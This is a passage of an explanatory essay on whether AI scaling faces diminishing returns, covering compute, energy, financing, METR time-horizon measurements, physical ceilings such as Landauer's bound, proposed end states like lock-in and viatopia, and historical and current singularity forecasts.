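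*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes trained in different ways and found that their benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. Small models score no better than chance on some of those benchmarks, so the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which improves smoothly long before the model starts getting answers right. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) relates benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss. It finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

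*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then rises as models grow. Some abilities, called "emergent", seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), later work suggests that such an ability often appears when the loss passes a threshold, though many readers had taken these abilities as a sign that nobody could forecast capability. So a company can predict the loss of its next model quite well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

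### Reinforcement training and longer answers

The Chinchilla formula covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement training, in which they attempt problems, receive a score and become more likely to repeat what worked. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the success rate $R$ as an S-curve:

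$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the highest rate the training can reach, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% and can reach 80%, with $B = 1$. It scores about 25% at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 75% at ten times that and 79% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases each add about 25 points, and the third adds five.

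This limit applies to one model, one training method and one kind of problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the same experiments, reports that a larger model given a sixth as much reinforcement training overtook a smaller one. A company that reaches the limit with one model can therefore pre-train a bigger one and apply reinforcement training to that, if it can afford to.

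It is harder to predict where the curve will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a law in which success rises with the logarithm of computing power, and finds that both fit the data almost perfectly. The flattening usually appears only at amounts of training that most researchers can't afford. Forecasts were accurate up to about twice the computing power in mathematics, and less accurate in coding and planning. Forecasts of pre-training loss, by contrast, have worked over a roughly twentyfold range.

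Reinforcement training was also cheap at first, so companies could get the early gains from scaling it at little extra cost. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Companies can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. This often improves the answers, but the cost recurs with every question, while the cost of training is spread over all of a model's users. Long answers also make running costs matter more, so companies deliberately train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget.

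### Chips, electricity and money

Computing power grows when companies buy more chips and when each chip gets better, but chips improve slowly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses a figure of 1.4-fold a year for better hardware. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years before a fixed budget could buy ten times as much computation, so faster growth requires more money and more buildings.

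Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors could in theory pay for several more tenfold increases in computing power but will hesitate to do so all at once. They are likely to invest, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next step. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger data centres take longer to plan, supply and build. Growth in computing power would then slow even without any shortages.

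Chips need fast memory as well as processing speed. At two bytes per parameter, a model of Chinchilla's size needs 140 gigabytes for its parameters alone, and long answers take more because the model has to store intermediate results. A shortage of memory can therefore hold back a company with plenty of processors. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Amazon and Alphabet are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. This gives buyers more choice but doesn't by itself add factories to make the chips.

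Electricity supply depends partly on politics. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 12-member expert panel's finding that AI investment was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. A week before the panel published its report in November, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Local refusals like these add to the delays that Epoch describes, but they don't cap the country's computing power, since companies can build elsewhere. Nvidia and SpaceX have even presented a computing platform for data centres in orbit.

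The clearest signs of strain are financial. In NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak*, the investment bank Jefferies puts expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at more than $1.04 trillion in 2027. Amazon and Alphabet had negative cash flow of $35 billion and $9 billion in their September figures, and investors were demanding higher interest on the bonds of three of the four companies. According to Világgazdaság, AI-related borrowers had issued over $500 billion of debt in 2026 by December, including $279 billion from the largest cloud companies, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. OpenAI might spend $45 billion more in the year than it took in, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had earlier forecast.

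The money has not run out. Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year and Amazon's had grown by 39%, so customers were buying much of what the companies built. But another tenfold increase in the four companies' spending would take it above $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of everything the United States produces. A single training run uses only a small part of the companies' spending, so the largest runs could keep growing for a while by taking a bigger share, but not indefinitely.

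### Whether more capability is worth paying for

Investors will keep paying only if they expect customers to value better models. Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, said in November that customers' use of AI was no longer rising enough to offset falling prices. Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Jevons paradox broke" over the previous two months. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines could raise Britain's coal consumption, because people found new uses for cheaper power. If AI becomes 10% cheaper, customers have to use about 11% more of it to keep total spending the same.

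Glyman's explanation is that many jobs don't need a smarter model. If accounting needs the equivalent of an IQ of 120, for example, an accountant might benefit greatly when a model improves from 90 to 115 but not when it improves from 120 to 150. This is plausible for office work, but two months is a short time. A few large companies could also have produced the change, because 1% of Ramp's customers account for 80% of all its customers' spending on AI tokens. Glyman said the change might not last.

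An AI company's own research differs from accounting in this respect because nobody has found a level of ability beyond which a better researcher is useless. Falling commercial value would therefore affect self-improvement mainly by cutting off its funding. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Világgazdaság reports that only 27% of this went on serving paying customers. The rest covered training, research and free users, which are the easiest places for a company to save money if investors lose patience.

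### Text and time

At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text a model needs grows with the square root of the computing power used to train it. A model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power would need 14 trillion tokens, and one trained with ten thousand times as much would need 140 trillion. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. The Stanford panel likewise says companies are running short of new high-quality text.

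Some evidence suggests that better training text can partly make up for having less of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model trained on higher-quality data needs fewer tokens per parameter. AI-written problems also ease the shortage somewhat, though mainly in mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues add that people, however many are available, may struggle to write useful examples for systems that already outperform them.

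A company could also use its existing chips for longer training runs, but beyond a certain length it would do better to start later. Suppose that better software and hardware together multiply what a dollar of computing achieves by 4.2 each year, and that a company can't change its methods during a run. Of all the runs that finish on a given day, the best one lasts $1/\ln 4.2$ years, or a little over eight months. A longer run would achieve less because it started with worse methods. Since the largest runs already take three months or more, extending them to this length would give less than three times the computation, and a company can do that only once.

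### What the measurements show

Models now reach near-perfect scores on hard benchmarks within a few generations, partly because percentage scores don't rise in proportion to the odds of solving a problem. If each new model multiplies those odds by ten, successive scores might be 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Since the models improve by the same factor each time, the jump in the middle and the flattening at the end are not evidence of an explosion or a plateau in capability.

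The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that scores on it have risen steadily for years, and that a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. At a doubling every four months, that would be about 15 points a year. Such steady progress is compatible with diminishing returns to computing power, because companies have kept multiplying their computing power.

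METR's longest time horizons have become hard to interpret. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the data and depends largely on the shape METR assumed for the curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update on 20 November. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longest horizons therefore depend partly on these estimates.

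The new results show no slowdown on tasks that a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish was doubling every 3.6 months, slightly faster than before.

Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If scaling improves performance on such tasks only slightly, capability could keep rising on most published charts while people still do the work that is hard to automate.

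Naam thinks the charts are already misleading. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own work and nine minutes in Google's. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

His case against reading benchmark hours as hours of real work is convincing. Part of the gap arises because an expert may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the skilled generalists whose times set its length, but that doesn't explain all of it. The slow growth is weaker evidence, because people tend to give a better assistant harder and vaguer work, which can hold the success rate down even as the assistant improves. OpenAI would have to run its old and new models on the same set of real tasks to settle the question.

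### The case for slowing and the case against

In February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He thought companies could increase reinforcement training about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and then tenfold again, after which the cheap gains would be over. He expected scaling to continue, but to matter perhaps half as much as it had.

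He also warned that benchmarks would hide some of the slowdown. Companies can raise a score by spending more on each answer, and a benchmark that ignores cost shows this as ordinary progress. Reinforcement training works best where someone can check the answer, and benchmark results have become less representative of performance on other tasks, as he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. METR's results on judgment nine months later fit that prediction well. The rest of his forecast is about years that hadn't begun when he made it, so strong results in 2026 don't refute it.

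LeCun objects that AI learns far more slowly than a teenager learning to drive. That could remain true even if every curve in this section continues, because the Chinchilla formula describes how well a model performs after training on trillions of tokens, not whether it could have done as well with fewer. But slow learning need not prevent self-improvement if a system's makers can give it enough practice at AI research.

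*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that doing the same thing on a larger scale would eventually stop producing gains. But researchers have already twice found something new to scale, and may do so again. Even if they don't, better algorithms have about the same effect each year as tripling computing power, and better hardware adds a further factor of about 1.4. Together these give a 4.2-fold gain each year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment doesn't grow relative to the economy.

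Almost all of that depends on the threefold figure, which comes from years when laboratories were also buying far more chips for experiments. If they stopped, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. How much more slowly depends on how much better algorithms require more chips for experiments, which is still unsettled. Whether a software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips depends on the same thing.

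METR's investigation at Anthropic found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. This is the best evidence for continued progress, because METR saw internal data that no other outsider has seen. But Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times and had little confidence in its conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. Naam cites work by Imas and Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, while METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress will slow when spending slows.

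Growth in computing power will probably slow, because each further step costs much more and takes much longer to build. Capability gains on tasks whose results can be checked have so far shown little sign of slowing.

### What a slowdown would rule out

A slowdown in scaling would undermine any forecast that extends the trends of the past few years, because those trends include rapid growth in spending. It would also make it less likely that today's methods will reach superintelligence through scale alone. Human-level AI might still arrive later through better algorithms. An intelligence explosion driven by software would also remain possible, since it depends on what AI researchers can achieve with the chips already installed. Continued scaling would not establish that a singularity is under way, because progress can stay steady rather than accelerate even when a company multiplies its inputs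 every year.

A slowdown would look different for each of the three kinds of diminishing returns. For prediction error, the sign would be a large training run whose loss was clearly worse than the trend from smaller runs. Only the AI companies would see that, and they have little reason to announce it. For economic value, the sign would be total spending on AI that stayed flat or fell through several price cuts and for more than two months.

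To measure capability, outsiders could use METR's new set of tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of one working week in November 2026 will grow to ten working weeks by November 2027. If the doubling time has lengthened to eight months, it will grow to a little under three. These outcomes are far enough apart to distinguish even with considerable measurement error, provided that METR can still find long enough tasks and that the cost of running the models on each task, relative to a person's wages, stays about the same.

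A flatter curve could still have a political cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models for safety reasons, and Anthropic has postponed training its next generation by at least six weeks, to January. Companies can also choose not to release their best models. Diminishing returns would be a more convincing explanation if the curve flattened at several companies, in unreleased models as well as public ones, while their computing power was still growing.

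## Ceilings, plateaus and the missing destination

Diminishing returns can slow the improvement of AI for decades without stopping it. Improvement stops only if there is a ceiling, a level that capability approaches but doesn't pass. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and they would end an intelligence explosion at very different levels of capability.

### Six ceilings

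The highest ceiling is the limit on what intelligence itself can achieve. A perfect chess player would still lose to a grandmaster if it had to start without its queen, and a perfect scientist would still need experiments to learn what it couldn't deduce. Chaotic systems would stay hard to predict. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

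Resources are another limit, because a system the size of a galaxy might be more intelligent than any that a single star could power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates that solar power collected on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, and that collecting all of the sun's output would supply a billion times more than that. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need the sun's entire output after about 41 years. Further growth would then depend on reaching other stars. The volume of a sphere expanding at a fixed speed grows only as the cube of time, so a civilisation that had been spreading for 1,000 years would need another 260 to double its territory.

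The current hardware and algorithmic paradigms may both reach their limits well before computing reaches the limits of physics. Even the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows. Ord doubts that today's architectures and training methods, even with unlimited computing power, would succeed at work that no simple procedure can score, such as judging a philosophical argument.

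Training data limits what an AI system can learn because skilled people have left much of what they know unwritten. A system that had read every surgical textbook would still lack what surgeons learn by handling living tissue, and rereading the textbooks wouldn't supply it.

Finally, the climb may stall early because the AI that starts it has some weakness. A system that is excellent at making training cheaper but can't tell which research questions matter might use up the easy improvements and get no further. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful, which is the sort of result one would expect from such a system.

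As Ord points out, an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions that began with different systems might stop at different levels. Writers on the subject often assume that an explosion would stop only at those limits, so they describe the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. But several of the ceilings on the list need not be permanent. Kurzweil's forecasts rely on engineers replacing each technology as it levels off, as they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. A change of method could remove any limit on the list except those of intelligence and resources.

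### How far chips are from Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, and the entropy removed from the bit must reappear in the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the bound is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

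Comparing this with real chips requires an assumption about how many bits a calculation must erase. Forethought assumes about ten for an operation on 8-bit numbers, mainly because two numbers go in and only one comes out. An ideal chip could then do about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule. Today's chips do about $10^{13}$, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement.

Most of that room is probably out of reach for CMOS, the silicon technology that is standard today. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the ceiling at about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. Even a stripped-down 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors, and a realistic one may switch thousands. The chip must also charge the wires between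 the transistors, which takes energy proportional to their length and to the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and lower voltages would help, but a circuit running at much less than 0.1 volts would make too many errors to be practical.

The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it had been, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years and be used up in the mid-2040s.

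The distance to Landauer's bound looks much shorter if one counts the bits that chips actually discard. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) found a gap of only three orders of magnitude for a server of the time, on the pessimistic assumption that every transistor discards a bit. The gap is similar for the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and draws 700 watts. If each transistor discarded a bit in each cycle, the chip would be using about 1,700 times the minimum energy. The rest of the gap comes from discarding bits that the arithmetic doesn't require the chip to discard. By Ho and colleagues' count, the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle, though turning two 16-bit numbers into one requires erasing only about 16 bits.

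Actual memory cells may never reach Landauer's bound. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that DRAM, the main memory of most computers, missed the bound in measurements even when erasure took effectively unlimited time, because the cells couldn't start from thermal equilibrium, as the ideal process requires. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites theoretical work suggesting that the energy needed to erase a bit also rises in proportion to the speed of erasure. If that held for real memories, standard chips would reach a physical limit within two decades, whereas at current rates they would reach Landauer's bound only at the end of the century.

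Landauer's bound applies only to computing that erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, could in principle use less energy. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require substantial changes to chip design.

### From human speed to a plateau

A ceiling limits how far capability can rise, and a minimum time for each round of improvement limits how fast. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, capability grows linearly if each round adds the same amount and exponentially if each adds the same percentage. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and divides the resulting explosion into four phases, numbered 0 to 3.

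Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of research makes AI software 20% more efficient. In phase 0 people do all the research and a round takes 26 weeks, so efficiency grows by 44% a year. In phase 1 AI takes over a growing share of the work, and each round is 10% shorter than the one before. Growth is now faster than exponential. If the rounds could keep shrinking at this rate forever, infinitely many of them would fit into 260 weeks, and efficiency would reach infinity after five years.

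But suppose no round can take less than a week. Phase 1 then ends after 31 rounds and about 4.8 years, with efficiency up 285-fold. In phase 2, efficiency grows by 20% a week, which is exponential again but multiplies it 13,000-fold every year. If the software has room for a trillionfold improvement in all, at that rate it would reach its ceiling a little over two years later, but growth slows near the ceiling, so it would take somewhat longer. This slowdown is phase 3, which ends in a plateau.

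The approach of the plateau would be hard to see. The simplest equation for growth under a ceiling $K$ is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

When $A$ is 1% of $K$, the growth rate is only 1% below its full value, a difference too small to measure in practice. If the full rate is 20% a week, $A$ would grow from 1% to 50% of $K$ in about 25 weeks. People who saw exponential growth when $A$ was at 1% could easily expect it to continue for years.

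The phases depend on a constant percentage gain per round, which is a generous assumption if ideas get harder to find. They also depend on the process reaching its minimum generation time before it reaches the ceiling. If the software in the example had room for only a hundredfold improvement, growth would level off during phase 1 and there would be no fast exponential phase. Ord allows for other patterns, and for a process that stalls because its systems grow too complex, long before they are close to perfect.

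### Three ways to have no destination

A destination is a stable state that can be described and in which the process would end. Saying that a singularity has no destination could mean that growth never levels off, that it levels off at a point nobody can predict, or that capability levels off but what people or machines do with it remains open. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

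Endless growth is mathematically possible, as the rule $dA/dt = A\log A$ shows. Physics makes it hard to believe, at least if the growth must keep accelerating. A fixed amount of hardware can run only finitely many different programs, so one of them is the best, and improving on it requires more hardware, which takes more matter and energy. In the exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil himself doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

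The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a living being could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy. It would spend a fixed fraction of what was left in each period of activity, hibernate in between, and think more slowly as the universe cooled. Even if that worked, its thinking would keep slowing down, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would speed up.

An unpredictable plateau is much easier to defend. Forethought's estimate of the ceiling for software shows how little anyone knows about where it is. It assumes that a person learns over a lifetime with about $10^{24}$ operations, which is an estimate, and that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with $10^{29}$, which is a guess. If the model's operations are as useful as the brain's, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Better schooling and a better design than evolution's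 might add another four to ten. The total is between nine and fifteen orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of twelve is the trillionfold improvement used in the example above.

The two ends of that range differ by a factor of a million. Better chips, and more of them, could add 11 more orders of magnitude on Earth, or 20 with all of the sun's energy. These are gains in effective computing power, and nobody knows how to convert them into gains in intelligence. This uncertainty comes from the limits of present knowledge rather than from the process itself, and research could narrow the range.

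Someone who knew exactly how many operations per joule the last generation of chips would manage still wouldn't know how people would use them, whom they served, or whether people were better off. The philosopher William MacAskill complained to 80,000 Hours that the AI companies are heading towards a vision of society that is "just a void", and said he had no clue himself what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a future of abundance could be a moral catastrophe, because the best futures are a narrow target. On this reading, a singularity lacks a destination because greater capability doesn't determine how it will be used.

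### Accounts that name an end state

Kurzweil's destination is the most specific. In *The Singularity Is Near* he divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and a last one in which "The Universe Wakes Up". The singularity belongs to the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outwards from Earth until it saturates all matter and energy.

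This is a destination for intelligence, but it leaves open almost everything about what the intelligence does. Kurzweil fills the gap by assuming that machines embedded in human society will reflect human values. He also thinks that evolution leads towards greater beauty, creativity and love. The first claim is a hope about engineering and politics, and a trend in computing power can't support either claim.

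Bostrom's candidate is technological maturity, the state of a civilisation close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* explains, he has also conjectured that a civilisation would eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow if it doesn't stop its scientific and technological work. The conjecture depends heavily on that proviso, much as Chalmers's argument depends on "absent defeaters". It also gives no date, and a civilisation might leave a possible technology unbuilt because it was too expensive or nobody wanted it. Still, maturity is a good answer to people who believe in endless growth. It describes a plateau without requiring anyone to know its height, and it is compatible with almost any way of life.

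Lock-in would fix a society's way of life by making one set of values, institutions or rulers so secure that nothing later could dislodge it. Human dictators die and their successors change course, but a regime enforced by AI systems that can copy their goals exactly might avoid both problems. One possible form of lock-in is Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

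*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) treats lock-in as a way to influence the long-term future that is separate from preventing extinction and similar disasters. Lock-in can happen before technology matures, and it doesn't have to preserve anything good. In an interview summarized by Rob Wiblin, MacAskill warns that locking in today's best guesses would risk making undetected errors permanent. Lock-in is therefore a real destination, but a prediction that the process ends there is incomplete unless it specifies whose values would be locked in.

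### Aiming for a waystation

If nobody knows the right end state, it might be better to aim for a good position from which to look for one. MacAskill (2026) proposes this in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* and calls such a position "viatopia". A society in viatopia hasn't reached the best possible future but is well placed to get close to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see the value of a good education.

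He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopias have a bad record, and that fixing problems one at a time gives no way to rank many huge problems that arise at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, a very low risk of catastrophe, and a way of deliberating that lets better arguments win.

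The long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord promoted earlier, is one version of the idea. Humanity would first make itself safe and then debate the nature of the good life until it had worked out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now thinks this might not take many calendar years, since superintelligent systems could do a great deal of thinking quickly. Another candidate is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try out different ideals and anyone may move from one community to another.

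He formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, with "best feasible" meaning the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction counts as zero, a society with an even chance of that outcome and an even chance of extinction would just qualify. That fits badly with his own list, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe. For people who don't think value can be measured on a numerical scale, he offers an alternative definition that requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society with even odds fails that test, so the alternative is the better definition even for people who think value can be measured numerically.

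Commenting on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. A decent reply is that peace and a low risk of catastrophe, which are on MacAskill's list, would help on the way to nearly any destination, but this doesn't cover the parts of the list about reflection. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a rule that better arguments should win is no help until somebody can say how to tell. He thinks this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophical reasoning should work, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Mathers also pointed out that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, which is a strange omission when lock-in by a few rulers is among the main dangers.

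A commenter named Simon asked where viatopians and protopians would act differently, given that both want peace and abundance. MacAskill's own example is whether to accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, but he doesn't say in the essay which option his view recommends.

Simon also suggested that markets might reach a good future by themselves, given competition and suitable taxes. Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is compatible with billions of people living in poverty. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan. Tristan Katz worried instead that a positive vision makes a dangerous transition look attractive when the priority should be to delay it. He compared offering such a vision to describing a good nuclear future just before the invention of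 the bomb.

None of this shows that the idea is wrong, but so far it is more useful for ruling things out than for choosing between policies. For example, it rules out irreversible commitments to one group's values, because they close off the search for something better.

### Whether a process needs an end

A process can be well defined without having an end point, so a missing destination doesn't by itself make the idea of a singularity incoherent. Evolution consists of inheritance, variation and differences in reproduction, and biologists can study it without knowing of any final species. Bostrom (2009) writes that human evolution is still going on, probably unusually fast because people have changed their habitat so much. That claim makes sense even if nobody knows what humans are evolving into. Economists likewise measure growth every quarter without having a final level of income in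 mind.

The equations for self-improving AI work in the same way. A rule such as $dA/dt = f(A)$ gives the rate of change at each level of capability. Together with a starting point, it determines the whole path, whether or not the path levels off. The definition of a singularity also concerns the speed of change relative to human foresight, so it would apply whether the change ended in a plateau, in lock-in or not at all.

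These comparisons only help someone who can say what drives the process. Biologists can identify the mechanisms of evolution and observe them in bacteria within days. Someone who says that a singularity is under way, has no destination and can't be described has identified no such mechanism, so evolution's lack of an end point doesn't support their claim. Evolution also offers little reassurance about where an undirected process leads. Bostrom asks in *The Future of Human Evolution* whether we can trust it to take our species in desirable directions, and a theory can be coherent even if the process it describes leads somewhere undesirable.

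People contradict themselves when they combine certain claims about the singularity. Growth can't both continue forever and settle at an unknown level. People also can't take a finite-time singularity literally and then describe the progress that follows it, because the equation has no values after the date when capability becomes infinite. Forecasting life after that date requires a different model, with a ceiling or a minimum generation time.

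## How uncertain the timing is

We could know when a singularity will happen without knowing where it will lead. People have been proposing dates for more than a century, and several of those dates have now passed.

### Dates that have come due

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this kind of extrapolation back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining and later extended it to human thought. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. Adams divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, the next would last 17 years and the one after that four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Extending the mechanical phase by a century gives 2025. The result also depends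 on the unit of time, because the square root of 300 years is 17 years, while the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years.

The most precise date came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who wrote in *Science* in 1960 that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains. In billions of people, the curve is

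$$N(t) = \frac{179}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

This gives a world population of about 96 billion for 2025, but the real figure was 8.2 billion, according to a researcher quoted in enikos.gr's *Το 1960 επιστήμονες προέβλεψαν ότι το τέλος του κόσμου θα ερχόταν*.

The forecast did well for three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, and population began to fall behind it only in about 1993. But population growth had stopped accelerating by about 1970. There were about 3.7 billion people then, while the forecast gave only 3.3 billion, so the slowdown took more than twenty years to bring the total below the forecast. Anyone watching only the total would have thought the forecast was on course long after the feedback behind it had weakened.

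enikos.gr gives the published margin of error as about 5.5 years, so on paper the forecast runs until 2032. But to fit the population of 2025, the date would have to move to about 2047, nearly four times the margin. The margin covered errors in fitting the curve to old population estimates, and it couldn't cover the possibility that people would start having fewer children.

Predictions about machines are harder to compare because they are about different events. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, by which he means the fusion of human and machine intelligence, in 2045. If a machine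 outthought every human in 2030, Vinge would be right, but we would still know little about whether people will have merged with computers by 2045.

Good was looking 35 years ahead, Vinge at most 37 and Kurzweil 40. In 1985 Solomonoff also put his starting point 40 years away. That distance hardly changed while the evidence changed a great deal, so it probably reflects how far ahead people like to forecast as well as what they knew. Kurzweil, however, has not moved his dates later, and he repeated both in 2024.

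### Today's forecasts side by side

The boldest current date comes from the investor Nathan Benaich, who ends a list of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. Benaich scored the previous year's ten predictions himself, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction to meet all its conditions. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to meet, because he doesn't define AGI.

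Other forecasters do define their event. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder". They work at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

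| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A singularity, which he ties to the pace of science | Began in 2026 |
| Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | An AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Mid-2028 |
| AI Impacts survey, first question | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
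| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, second question | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

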